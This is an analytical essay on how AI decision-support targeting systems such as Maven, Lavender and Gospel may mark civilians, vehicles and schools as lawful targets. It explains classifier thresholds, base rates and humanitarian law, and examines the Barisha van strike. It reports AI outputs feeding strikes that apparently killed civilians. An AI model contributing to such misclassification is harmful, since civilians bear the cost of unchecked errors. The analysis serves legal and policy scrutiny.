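# How AI targeting systems that put efficiency first come to treat civilians and civilian objects as targets

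## How a military target is chosen and where AI comes in

AI targeting systems are computer programs that armed forces use to find people, vehicles and buildings, rank them by military importance, and recommend which to attack. Satellites, drones, radar and intercepted communications produce far more material than analysts can go through by hand, and the software sorts it faster than any human staff could. Armies have reportedly used such programs in Gaza, in Ukraine and in the American air campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. In that campaign, US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, by the White House's count. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on an AI program to pick out the most important targets.

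AI targeting software that its makers and users have tuned for speed, volume or mission success may mark a civilian, a civilian's car or a school as a lawful target, and the mistake may get through every later check before the weapon lands. How armed forces choose targets determines where such a mistake enters and who could stop it.

### From a first sighting to a strike

NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) divides targeting into a repeating cycle of six phases: the commander's guidance, target development, analysis of which weapons or other means would suit the targets, the commander's decision, the mission, and assessment of its results. National doctrines divide the cycle differently, but a single target goes through much the same steps in all of them.

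Analysts first look for people, places and equipment that may serve the enemy and list them as candidate targets. Being on this list does not make them lawful to attack. NATO warns that the word "target" does not by itself mean that forces may lawfully attack, and it requires a legal assessment before any engagement.

Staff then have to make a positive identification, which in doctrine means establishing with reasonable certainty that what they have found is a valid military objective. This involves both its location and its function. Location is usually easier to establish. The US Air Force's 2021 doctrine, *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, separates a target's physical features, which the senses or a sensor can detect, from its functional ones, which are often hard to discern because nobody can observe them directly. Working out a function can take speculation and a good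 deal of inference, for example when staff must judge whether a man filmed loading a pickup truck is a fighter.

Vetting checks that inference. NATO leaves it to member states, so its rigour depends on the country, but the alliance has its own "quality control" step, in which intelligence staff assess the accuracy of the material behind each target. A validation board of operations, intelligence and legal staff, chaired by the commander or a delegate, then reviews the candidate. The board considers whether the target serves the commander's objectives, whether the law and the rules of engagement (a force's own orders on when it may use force) permit an attack, and whether the sources are credible. Targets that pass go on a target list. A separate no-strike list contains objects that law or policy protects, such as hospitals, but the list only helps protect buildings that someone has entered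 on it.

Legal review runs alongside these steps. According to NATO, legal advisers should take part from the beginning and may ask for more intelligence, but they only advise, and the commander remains responsible. Trained analysts also estimate collateral damage, the incidental harm an attack would do to civilians and their property.

A commander who holds what the doctrine calls target engagement authority then decides whether to approve the strike, and may be able to delegate that authority to subordinates. The people who carry out the strike must still call it off if it becomes apparent that the objective is not military. In the assessment afterward, staff estimate the damage, recommend whether to strike again and track civilian casualties. Their findings inform the next round of targeting. If they record a strike on a misidentified house as a success, nobody has a reason to investigate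 why it was misidentified.

Some targets don't allow time for the full process. Deliberate targeting covers targets known early enough to plan for. Dynamic targeting covers those that turn up too late for the plan, usually within the current 24-hour period, or whose circumstances change. The US Air Force cautions against equating the two with fixed and moving targets, since planners can often schedule an attack on something that moves. For dynamic targets, the US Department of Defense's manual on joint targeting (2018) compresses the sequence into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Staff may still have to develop and validate an unexpected target, but much faster. Some targets are also time-sensitive, because they threaten friendly forces or offer a valuable but brief opportunity, and NATO accepts that engaging them may mean taking more risk. Fast software is most attractive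 in these conditions, because a slow check can leave friendly forces in danger or let the target escape.

### What the software does at each step

"AI" covers several different kinds of program. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) object to the general term because a criticism that holds for one kind of system often fails for another. Four kinds matter for targeting.

Computer vision, which detects and labels objects in images, helps find targets. This was the original purpose of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to sort through drone footage. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg journalist who wrote a book about the project, described its early difficulties in the interview *The AI War on Iran* (Democracy Now!, 2026). An object might occupy as few as three pixels, and the algorithms could not tell a weapon on someone's shoulder from a basket of groceries, which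 experienced human screeners could do. Microsoft, one of the contractors, aimed to distinguish men, women and children but at one point settled for two classes, "people and vehicles". Manson stresses that this early case does not represent the current algorithms, which improved markedly once the United States began looking for Russian equipment for Ukraine in 2022. American staff once passed on the position of what they took to be a mobile missile launcher, and Ukrainian forces hit it 18 minutes later.

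Scoring models are used in identification, for questions that a camera cannot settle. They compare what is known about a person or a building with what is known about earlier targets. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, give the example of someone whose daily habits correlate with those of other suspected targets. The habits serve as a proxy, a measurable sign that stands in for what the analyst wants to know. Resembling people who were only suspected is weaker evidence than resembling people known to have fought. The best-known case is Lavender, which the Israeli military reportedly used to score people in Gaza. Its counterpart for buildings, tunnels and other infrastructure is Gospel, which according to Wood and colleagues draws on drone footage, intercepted communications and data on the movements of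 individuals and groups. Israel maintains that a human operator must always approve a strike, and has likened the system to a glorified spreadsheet.

Data platforms connect the steps. Project Maven grew into the Maven Smart System, which is made by the software company Palantir and combines radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, intercepted communications and other feeds into one picture of the battlefield. Klare reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a Palantir conference in March 2026 that it replaced "eight or nine systems". An officer can select a target on the screen, see which unit is best placed to strike it, and receive a proposed route of attack and choice of munition. By Manson's count, the system has more than 25,000 user accounts across the US military. *Beyond Targeting*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging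 Technology (CSET), cites media reports that Maven was key to sustaining the pace of strikes on Iran. It is hard to establish from outside how much of that pace was due to the software, and Manson does not attribute the thousand targets of the first 24 hours to AI alone.

Large language models, programs that process and produce text, are the latest addition to targeting. Klare writes that after Anthropic's model Claude was merged with Maven in late 2024, commanders could call up lists of targets by category (radar stations, missile batteries, senior commanders), have them ranked by strategic importance, and get a new list within minutes of the damage reports. The US military has since barred Anthropic, which refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and has recruited OpenAI and other companies instead. Another firm, Primer, markets software that picks Russian speech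 out of intercepted audio, translates it and summarizes it in bullet points. Wood and colleagues note that such a system may flag a harmless local expression as suspicious if its developers trained it poorly on the dialect.

AI therefore has a role in most of the targeting cycle. Blanchard and Bruun find current or imminent uses in nominating targets, tracking them during a mission and assessing the damage, though they think its use in setting a campaign's overall aims is still more aspiration than fact. The Israeli military describes a narrower role. According to an article in *JUSTICE*, the journal of the International Association of Jewish Lawyers and Jurists, its position is that AI only helps gather intelligence early in a target's "life cycle", and that officers and lawyers corroborate and review the result afterwards. Dorsey and Bo (2025), who examine the reported Israeli practice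 since October 2023 in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, argue instead that the systems take part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, and that this can constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions. The two accounts differ less on the facts than they seem to, because the early step determines which people and buildings the later reviewers look at.

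### Decision support systems and autonomous weapons

All the programs described so far are decision support systems, which find, rank or recommend targets while people decide what to do. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. It need not contain any AI, and some writers count landmines as autonomous weapons. Blanchard and Bruun see the practical difference in how an error leads to harm. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant attacks unless something prevents it, whereas the same error in a decision support system does harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it.

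The line between them is not always clear. The American Patriot missile system has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage a detected target, and an automatic mode, in which it fires on its own. Ukrainian firms sell modules that let a drone finish its attack after jamming cuts its link to the pilot. South Korea's Cheongeom anti-tank missile can reportedly lock on to fixed targets in an emergency without its operator, using an algorithm that its developers trained on more than 800,000 frames. Wood and colleagues calculate that this many frames would make less than ten hours of film and ask whether that is enough, though they acknowledge that the developers probably chose the images carefully.

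Lavender, Gospel and the Maven Smart System are all decision support systems, so how well people check their output matters as much as how well the software works.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

A program that flags targets is a classifier that sorts cases into "possible target" and "not a target". It can flag something that isn't a target or miss something that is. In an invented example, a classifier examines 1,000 people in a district, 50 of them fighters and 950 civilians. It flags 60 people, 40 fighters and 20 civilians.

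| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassification | Marking a protected person or object as a lawful target | Any of the 20 civilians on the list |
| Miss | The opposite error: failing to flag a real target | Any of the 10 fighters whom the software passed over |
| Score | The number a classifier gives to show how strongly a case resembles the targets in its training data | One man scores 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1 |
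| Threshold | The score above which the software flags a case | At a threshold of 0.80 he goes on the list, and his neighbour with 0.78 does not |
| False positive rate | The share of all civilians examined whom the software wrongly flags | 20 of 950, about 2 per cent |
| False discovery rate | The share of flagged cases that are in fact civilian | 20 of 60, about 33 per cent |
| Base rate | The share of real fighters or military objects among all cases examined | 50 of 1,000, or 5 per cent |

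A supplier could truthfully advertise that the software wrongly flags only 2 per cent of civilians, even though civilians make up 33 per cent of the people it flags. Lowering the threshold catches more of the fighters but generally also flags more civilians.

Misclassification accounts for only some civilian harm. When a bomb aimed at a correctly identified fighter also kills the family next door, the family has not been misclassified, and a separate legal test applies. Misclassification can also begin outside a classifier, for example with an outdated map, as apparently happened in the strike on the school at Minab in Iran.

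### The argument in four premises

The case against targeting systems that put efficiency first runs as follows:

1. In the data that such systems use, many protected people and objects resemble lawful targets.
2. A system tuned for efficiency gives too little weight to errors against civilians.
3. Human review does not catch enough of those errors.
4. Armed forces therefore hit more civilians than they would without AI.

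Much of the first premise follows from the difficulty of observing function. When sensors cannot show what a person or building does, that has to be inferred from appearance and habit. Evidence is needed to determine how often a resemblance to a military target is misleading.

The second premise concerns what developers and commanders choose to measure. In remarks broadcast by Democracy Now!, Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, compared the Iran campaign with the 2003 invasion of Iraq. He said that planning about a thousand targets for Iraq had taken 50 to 100 people six months, and that one person had now done the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. This is a company's claim about its own product, and it includes figures for targets and labour but not for how many of the targets were correctly chosen. A force may measure its errors separately, and the premise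 fails for any system whose designers gave those errors their proper weight.

The third premise rests on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Klare quotes Nilza Amaral of the research institute Chatham House, who fears that approval could become "a mere formality". The Israeli account of corroboration and legal review directly contradicts this premise, at least for Israel's own army.

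The fourth premise is the most disputed. Viveros Álvarez, a member of the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, argues in *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support* (2024) against relying on these systems because they could worsen civilian suffering. Proponents expect fewer human errors and better compliance with the law. *Designing Lawful Military AI*, from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, contrasts that hope with reports from Gaza that AI can aggravate unlawful harm. According to Manson, some of the people behind Project Maven sincerely held that hope. Several employees at Clarifai, a start-up that worked on the project, were uncomfortable with it, but the company's leaders told her that the US colonel in charge had convinced them by arguing that AI would bring precision. Another person, whom she met through the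 colonel, told her that the United States regularly makes mistakes in war.

The argument has a gap, because its first three premises could all be true and the fourth false if analysts working without AI misidentify civilians even more often. AI can also lower the error rate and still increase the number of wrongful strikes. For example, a force might wrongly strike civilians in 10 of 100 attacks. If software halves that rate but lets the force carry out 300 attacks in the same period, the number of wrongful strikes rises from 10 to 15.

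## Who and what may lawfully be attacked

Counting wrongful strikes requires a standard for who is a civilian. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, provides one. Its basic rule, distinction, allows a force to direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives. Article 48 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military objectives, "at all times".

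More than 170 states have ratified the Protocol. According to Wikipedia's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, the United States and Iran signed it but did not ratify it, and Israel never signed. All three are still bound by customary law, which arises from what states do out of a sense of legal obligation. In 1996 the International Court of Justice called distinction an "intransgressible" principle of customary law. The definition of a military objective is also part of customary law, as Médecins Sans Frontières points out in its guide to humanitarian law, and it applies both in wars between states and in internal wars.

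### People

Under Article 50 of the Protocol, everyone is a civilian except members of a party's armed forces and inhabitants who spontaneously take up arms against an approaching invader. The armed forces consist of all organized units under a command responsible to that party. An enemy may attack their members whatever their job, an army cook as well as a rifleman, except for medical personnel and chaplains. Nor may it attack anyone who is *hors de combat* (out of the fight), which means surrendering, in enemy hands or too badly wounded to resist, as long as that person commits no hostile act and does not try to escape.

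Under Article 51, civilians are protected "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities", a phrase that the treaty does not define. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) discussed its meaning at five meetings between 2003 and 2008, each with 40 to 50 legal experts. *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (Melzer, 2009) presents the ICRC's own conclusions, which are not a consensus of the experts and do not bind states. *Totality of the Circumstances* (Krebsbach, 2017) contrasts the ICRC's approach with that of the US Department of Defense in its Law of War Manual.

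On the ICRC's reading, a person's position is as follows.

| Person | What decides it | When an enemy may attack |
|---|---|---|
| Soldier | Membership of a state's armed forces, normally under domestic law | At any time until discharge, unless *hors de combat* |
| Member of an armed group | A continuous combat function: a lasting role in the group that involves taking a direct part in hostilities | At any time until the person gives up the role, unless *hors de combat* |
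| Civilian taking a direct part in hostilities | A specific hostile act | During the act, including any preparation and travel that form part of it |
| Any other civilian | No such role and no such act | Never as a target, though an attack on something else may lawfully cause incidental harm |

The ICRC needed the idea of a continuous combat function because armed groups rarely issue membership cards and their members often wear no uniform. Melzer looks at what a person does for the group. If all members counted as civilians, he argues, a rebel army would belong to the civilian population, and its fighters could go home after each attack and be safe until the next, while government soldiers could be attacked at any time. If affiliation alone made someone a target, people could lose their protection through family ties or clan loyalty. Under Melzer's test, someone whose lasting role is to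 prepare, carry out or command hostile acts for the group is no longer a civilian. The same is true of a recruit whom the group has trained and equipped to fight but who has not yet seen action. Recruiters, financiers, propagandists and weapons smugglers remain civilians even if the group depends on them, unless their role also includes fighting. A man who returned to his village after basic training is also still a civilian.

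"Irregular fighter" is a common term for someone who fights without belonging to a state's regular forces. It has no legal meaning and can mislead, because it covers both full-time guerrillas, who may lawfully be attacked even while asleep, and villagers who join a single ambush, who may be attacked only while they are taking part in it.

Melzer sets three conditions, all of which a civilian's act must meet to count as direct participation in hostilities. First, the act must be likely to harm a party's military operations or capacity, or to kill or injure protected people or destroy protected objects. Second, it must cause this harm directly, in one causal step, either by itself or as an integral part of a specific operation. Third, its purpose must be to support one party to the conflict by harming another, a condition Melzer calls belligerent nexus.

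The requirement that participation be direct excludes most of what a population does for its army. Growing food, lending money and making ammunition may all be indispensable to the fighting, but they only build up the capacity to do harm. A lookout at an ambush may take a direct part even if the attackers could manage without one. The experts discussed a woman who repeatedly looked into a building where troops had taken cover, so that she could indicate the troops' position to the attackers. She used no weapon, and whether she took a direct part depended on how important her information was to that particular attack. The experts could not agree about people who make improvised bombs. Melzer treats planting and detonating the device as direct participation and assembling it in a workshop as indirect, but some experts thought that making bombs could sometimes amount to preparing a specific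 operation.

The condition of belligerent nexus excludes violence and disruption that are not meant to help either side. Civilians who use force against soldiers to stop them from looting or raping are not taking part in hostilities, and neither are refugees so numerous that they block a road an army needs. Villagers who block the same road to delay government troops while insurgents withdraw may well be taking part, though from the air they could look the same as the refugees.

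Participation can begin long before any shooting. Loading bombs onto an aircraft for an attack is part of that attack, even if the aircraft does not leave until the next day, but moving bombs to a storehouse for unspecified later use is not. Travelling to the site and back also counts as participation, until the person has, for example, hidden the weapon and returned to other activities. The person then regains protection from attack, however often they have fought.

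The experts disagreed about this "revolving door", as lawyers call it. Melzer defends it by arguing that nobody can reliably predict from a civilian's past acts whether he will fight again. Israel's High Court of Justice took the stricter view in 2006 that a civilian who has made a terrorist organization his "home" and commits a chain of hostile acts loses his immunity for the whole chain, including the short rests, which the court saw as only preparation for the next act. The disagreement matters for software that scores people by their past behaviour. On the ICRC's reading, even an accurate record of past attacks does not make a civilian a lawful target today, unless it shows that he has taken on a continuous combat function.

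### Buildings, vehicles and other objects

Article 52 also defines civilian objects by exclusion, as all objects that are not military objectives. A military objective must make "an effective contribution to military action" by its nature, location, purpose or use. Destroying, capturing or neutralizing it must also offer "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time.

A tank is military by nature, and a hill that commands a supply route may qualify by location. Use means what people are doing with the object now, and purpose means what they intend to do with it. The second test is separate because an army may gain nothing by attacking a military object, such as a barracks the enemy has abandoned for good.

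Many objects serve both soldiers and civilians. Lawyers call them dual-use objects, but the Protocol has no separate category for them. If a bridge passes both tests, it is a military objective even though commuters cross it all day. The commuters' protection then depends on the rule of proportionality in Article 51, which prohibits an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians and their property would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates.

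An object's status can also change with its use. A school becomes a military objective if soldiers set up a firing position in its classrooms and destroying that position offers a definite advantage. Once the soldiers have left and do not intend to return, the school is a civilian object again. The reliability of an entry in a target database therefore depends on how recently and how accurately someone checked what the building was being used for.

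Some objects also have special protection, such as medical units and transports, including hospitals, blood transfusion centres and medical depots, whether military or civilian (ICRC, 2017). With narrow exceptions, Article 56 of the Protocol also prohibits attacking dams, dykes and nuclear power stations, even those that have become military objectives, if an attack could release dangerous forces and cause severe civilian losses.

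### Hard cases

Carrying a rifle does not make a farmer a fighter, since he may carry it for protection against thieves or marauding soldiers. If he fired on a patrol last night and is ploughing his field this morning, whether an enemy may attack him depends on whether he has a continuous combat function in an armed group. If he does, the enemy may attack him even while he ploughs. If he joined in on impulse, he has regained his protection, and the authorities may arrest and prosecute him but not bomb him. Drone footage of him ploughing cannot show whether he has that function.

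Under the ICRC's interpretation, an armed group's cook or accountant is a civilian unless the job also involves fighting. Cooking for fighters is indirect support, even next to the firing line. An enemy may therefore target the uniformed cook of a state's army but not the insurgents' cook. Melzer accepts this asymmetry because formal membership determines the status of soldiers, while function is often the only way to determine status in an armed group. The accountant's name on the group's payroll, or his daily calls to its commanders, would not show whether his job also involves fighting.

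Whether a civilian driver carrying ammunition may be attacked depends on where he is taking it. According to Melzer, delivering it to an active firing position at the front is almost certainly direct participation, because it is part of ongoing combat. Taking the same load from a factory to a port is too remote from any particular attack to qualify. The truck is a military objective in both cases, but on the way to the port the attacker must count the driver's probable death as incidental harm. An analyst could therefore correctly mark the port-bound truck as a target, but would be wrong to mark the driver and track him home. A driver also keeps his protection if he does not know that someone has hidden a remote-controlled bomb in his vehicle.

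Police officers are civilians unless their state has incorporated their unit into its armed forces, in which case Article 43 requires the state to notify the other parties. Melzer adds that in an internal conflict, police can count as armed forces if they function as such, whatever domestic law calls them. Officers who suppress a riot or stop looters in a war zone may use considerable force without taking part in hostilities. Where an armed group governs territory and runs the police, this test implies that an officer's status depends on whether the job includes fighting for the group, since officers who fight and officers who don't can both have uniforms, guns and radios.

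If a fighter is in a taxi, an attacker has to assess the passenger, the driver and the car separately. A passenger with a continuous combat function is a lawful target on any journey. A driver who has simply picked up a fare is a civilian, and the attacker has to weigh his death against the expected military advantage. A driver who knowingly takes fighters to a particular attack is taking a direct part in hostilities, because transporting personnel for a specific hostile act is part of that act. Using the car for such a trip can make it a military objective. An hour later, with a different passenger, it is a civilian vehicle again, even if the attacker is still tracking it.

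A pickup can become a military objective if someone has mounted a gun on that particular pickup, is moving fighters or weapons in it, or plans to, but not because its model is popular among fighters. The model may be a good reason to look more closely, but thousands of farmers and builders may drive the same one.

An ambulance can lose its protection only if someone uses it outside its medical work to harm the enemy, for instance by delivering ammunition. Carrying a wounded fighter does not change its status, and the fighter is not a lawful target either, as long as his wounds leave him unable to defend himself and he commits no hostile act. Article 65, which covers civil defence organizations whose tasks include rescue and first aid, illustrates how strict the rules are. Their vehicles lose protection only if people use them for acts harmful to the enemy and then ignore a warning from the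 enemy, which must set a reasonable time limit where appropriate.

A school in a former barracks is a civilian object unless armed forces are using the building or intend to. The outer wall, the watchtowers and the old entry on a military map are evidence of its former use. A neighbouring block that soldiers still occupy is a separate object and has to pass the two tests on its own.

### The duty to verify, and what to do in doubt

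The facts that decide whether a target is lawful are often hidden, so the law also regulates how attackers establish them. Under Article 57, those who plan or decide on an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective, that it is neither a civilian nor a civilian object, and that it has no special protection. The same article requires a strike to be called off if the target turns out not to be military. Feasible precautions are those that are "practicable or practically possible" in the circumstances, including military ones, a definition Melzer adopts from other treaties on weapons. A staff with days to plan must therefore check more than a patrol under fire. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, considers the duty likely to be customary law as well, which would bind states that have not joined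 the Protocol.

If careful checking still leaves doubt about whether a person is a civilian, Article 50 requires attackers to consider that person a civilian. Article 52 similarly requires them, when in doubt, to presume that objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship, are not being used for military action.

Melzer thinks the presumption applies when there is doubt about whether a civilian's conduct amounts to direct participation, and all the more when there is doubt about whether someone has joined an armed group. The required certainty is what people can reasonably reach in the circumstances, given the intelligence they have, the urgency, and the harm a wrong decision could do to their own forces or to civilians. It need not match the certainty required in a criminal trial.

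The United States long rejected any such presumption. According to the first edition of its Law of War Manual, published in 2015, customary law contained none for persons or objects, though commanders could not attack on "merely hypothetical or speculative considerations". An Army legal deskbook quoted in Lawfare took the same position on objects, stating that US commanders apply one test to every target and act in good faith on the information available. The Manual argued that a presumption would demand more certainty than war allows and might encourage enemies to hide among civilians, which would put those civilians at greater risk.

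In July 2023 the Pentagon reversed its position and revised the manual to say that commanders must presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. In *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* (Articles of War, 2023), Caroline Krass, then the department's General Counsel, described this as a legal duty. She also pointed to a new section on verifying targets, with examples of common precautions, and stressed that the law doesn't prevent commanders from making timely decisions in good faith, even in high-intensity conflicts.

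Two law professors at the US Military Academy, Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, objected the next day in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023). Their main complaint is that the Protocol's rules apply only where there is doubt, whereas the new US wording makes civilian status the starting point for every target. They also note that the diplomats who wrote Article 50 deliberately replaced "presumed" with "considered", partly to make the rule easier for soldiers to understand, which suggests that the diplomats did not want a formal presumption with burdens of proof. Nasu and Watts consider it unsettled whether customary law requires one. They worry that troops will hesitate at the wrong moment, but they raise this as a question and cite no evidence that it happens.

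The two positions may be closer in practice than this suggests. Under the revised Manual, the presumption no longer applies once the available information indicates a military objective, and according to a footnote it should not be read as a rule of evidence. Both the old and new texts forbid attacks based on speculation. They differ mainly when a commander has almost no information either way, because the new wording makes clear that a lack of information counts against attacking.

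Nasu and Watts also read Article 52 narrowly, arguing that its presumption for objects does not cover means of transport because these are not normally dedicated to civilian purposes alone. On this reading, the presumption does not protect a pickup whose status is in doubt, although people inside it still count as civilians if their own status is in doubt. The attacker must still verify that the vehicle meets both tests for a military objective.

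States also disagree about how much doubt rules out an attack. The United Kingdom applies the rule only to "substantial doubt". Norway's military manual weighs the degree of doubt against the consequences of not attacking. On that approach, a man carrying a long object beside a road might be a lawful target if a convoy were about to pass him, but not if there were no troops for miles around. William Boothby, a writer on targeting law quoted in Articles of War, likewise thinks that an object's dubious character may justify attacking it when the alternative is to suffer a surprise attack.

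Other formulas try to state how certain an attacker must be. A group of experts convened at Harvard to restate the law of air and missile warfare would allow an attack on a civilian object whose status is in doubt only on "reasonable grounds to believe" that it has become, and remains, a military objective. Ted Richard, a US Air Force colonel, proposed "a good faith belief" instead. An officer who honestly trusts an unreliable informant or program may hold the belief in good faith without having reasonable grounds. None of these standards is a percentage, but a scoring program's threshold has to be a number, so whoever sets it also decides how much doubt to accept.

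The doubt rule applies only when someone doubts a target's status, which greatly limits its use against misclassification. A planner who is sure that a building is a barracks, because the file has listed it as one for years, has no reason under the rule to presume that it is a school. The planner can catch such an error only by carrying out the duty to verify, which applies whether or not the planner has doubts.

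### When the definition is too wide

A force that defines a target class too broadly can mark civilians as targets even if it follows its own procedure perfectly. Wolf divides the use of AI in targeting into stages. The first, which he calls legal qualification, is deciding which persons or objects, or which whole classes of them, count as lawful targets. Choosing a method and a set of features for sorting individuals into the class comes later. Armed forces often qualify classes collectively. In Wolf's example, forces declare certain members of an armed group hostile, and soldiers may then use deadly force against any member they have positively identified as belonging to that class. Soldiers therefore don't have to judge each person's conduct during a fight, but a mistake in the definition affects everyone it covers.

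In a hypothetical example, an organization that governs a territory employs 10,000 people. Of these, 6,000 fight in its armed wing, and 4,000 work as teachers, clerks and nurses and never take part in hostilities. A government defines everyone on the payroll as a target, and its software identifies all 10,000 and no one else. The false discovery rate is zero under the government's definition but 40 per cent under the ICRC's. Better data would not reduce the 40 per cent, and neither would a human reviewer who checked each name against the government's definition. The government might reply that the ICRC's guidance is not binding and that it reads the law differently, but that is a legal argument that no test of the software's accuracy could settle.

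The US strikes since September 2025 on boats that the US government accuses of carrying drugs show how much can depend on the definition, even without a classifier. The government has justified the strikes by claiming to be in an armed conflict with drug cartels. Two points in Melzer's earlier guidance count against this justification. Organized violence that falls short of armed conflict remains a matter for law enforcement, whether governments regard those responsible as terrorists, pirates or gangsters. Even in an armed conflict, people who smuggle goods for an armed group or help finance it remain civilians unless they also take a direct part in hostilities. Melzer acknowledges that gangs often operate in a grey zone where hostilities are hard to tell from crime. Under the guidance, the government would have to show that the cartels are organized armed groups fighting a party to a conflict,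 and that the people aboard had a combat function or were taking part in a specific hostile act, neither of which would be established by proof that a boat was carrying cocaine.

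## What a classifier's output says about a person or a vehicle

The argument's first premise is that many protected people and objects resemble lawful targets in the data. This premise is weak for tanks, because recognizing a tank is most of what it takes to identify a lawful target. It is much stronger for pickups or men with phones, because recognizing them provides little evidence of whether they are lawful targets, and analysts and their software have to infer the rest.

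### From pixels to a lawful target

An object detector is a model trained on images in which people have drawn boxes around objects and named them. Given a new image, it outputs its own boxes, each with a class name and a score. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes detections appearing inside yellow boxes on the user's screen. If a box contains a pickup, an attacker still has to draw several further conclusions, and each requires information that the image may not contain.

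| Conclusion | What the image can contribute | What has to come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| It is a vehicle | Shape, size, heat, movement | Little, if the view is clear |
| It is a pickup | The outline of a cab and an open bed | Training images of pickups from a similar height and angle |
| Fighters use it | A mounted gun, if nobody has covered it | Who drives it and for whom, what is under the tarpaulin, where it has been |
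| It is a lawful target now | Its position and any visible conduct | Whether the military use continues or someone intends it to, what advantage destroying it would bring, who else is inside |

An invented example shows how much the third step matters. A district has 2,000 pickups, and fighters use 100 of them. A detector that correctly identifies every pickup finds 2,000 vehicles, 95 per cent of them civilian. Analysts therefore have the software also check for a sign of military use, such as parking overnight near a known base. If 80 per cent of the fighters' pickups and 10 per cent of the others show this sign, the software flags 80 fighters' pickups and 190 civilian ones, so about 70 per cent of the flagged vehicles are still civilian.

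The calculation uses Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds that a vehicle is a real target by how many times as common the sign is among real targets as among other vehicles. The odds that a pickup belonged to fighters were 1 to 19, and the sign is eight times as common among fighters' pickups as among the rest, so the odds become 8 to 19. For only 10 per cent of the flagged vehicles to be civilian, the odds would have to be 9 to 1, and the sign would have to be 171 times as common among fighters' pickups. A parking place is not that distinctive, though a machine gun on the bed may be.

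### The van at Barisha

In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the village of Barisha in north-western Syria. About 300 metres away, three men were driving through the village in a van. One of them, Barakat Barakat, a 35-year-old father of five, later told NPR that they had finished a day's work at an olive press and bought coffee on the way, and that his friends were taking him home.

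Most of the American surveillance was aimed at the compound. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Maven's software detected a vehicle the military's human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack. Helicopters hit the van. Common Dreams reports that the men got out and came under fire again. Khaled Mustafa Qurmo, 27, and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, 30, died. Barakat lost his right arm and some use of his left hand.

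The US military rejects the claim that it harmed civilians, but its reasons have changed. It first said that the van had fired on the helicopters. In a formerly classified document from US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, the Pentagon acknowledged that this was untrue, according to Common Dreams. In a 14-page review, the military then concluded that the raid had harmed no civilians and that the men had shown "hostile intent" by ignoring warning shots. NPR obtained the review by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. Just Security's *Baghdadi Raid Documents Suggest New US Standards for Assessing Civilian Harm* and Truthout's *Secret Document Reveals US Covered Up Evidence of Civilian Deaths* both object that the troops fired the warning shots only seconds before the strike. The Just Security author works for Airwars, a monitoring group that had given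 evidence to the review. After an investigation by NPR, the Pentagon opened a second review, but it has not released the results.

Maven's part in the strike became public only in 2026, through Katrina Manson's book on the project (Shabibi 2026, *Maven's dawn*, Airwars version). In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix 2026), Manson says she spoke every Friday for a year with Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the project. People who built the software had good reason to remember a time it outperformed human observers, so their accounts may be more reliable about what it detected than about what happened as a result.

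The output correctly identified a vehicle on the road. If Barakat's account is true, people misclassified the van afterwards, taking it as hostile because it kept moving. They had very little time, since a van travelling at 40 kilometres an hour could cover 300 metres in 27 seconds, and the troops had to consider that it might be bringing reinforcements. But a frightened farm worker may also keep driving when he hears shots at night, and nothing in an image of the van distinguishes him from a fighter on his way to help. Without that detection, the van might have passed unharmed, unless the helicopter crews had spotted it.

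In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, Kraus (2026) recounts another live raid, in which an algorithm detected someone hiding in the bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. Such a detection could save a soldier's life, but it establishes only that a person is in the bushes, where people hide to escape soldiers as well as to ambush them.

### Scoring a person

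Some programs score people using records of their lives rather than images. Viveros Álvarez describes a hypothetical system that looks for collaborators of known enemy commanders by monitoring their social media connections, photographs, intercepted communications and the places they visit. Such a system takes more steps of inference than classifying a pickup does, and fewer of those steps can be checked.

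Phone records are tied to a device, but families share phones and people lend and sell SIM cards, so someone first has to establish who was carrying it. The calls then serve as a proxy for a relationship between two people. Call records normally contain the time, length and location of each call but not what anyone said, so a commander's doctor, landlord and deputy can all look alike. Viveros Álvarez warns that a system might flag people merely because they attended the same school as a fighter or shared an acquaintance with one. She offers no data on how often this happens.

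Even proof of a close working relationship would not establish the continuous combat function that the ICRC's test requires. Records can also be out of date, since the file of a man who stopped fighting in the spring still contains his calls and journeys from last winter. To establish his current role, analysts would need the content of his calls, the orders he received, or a witness who knows what he does.

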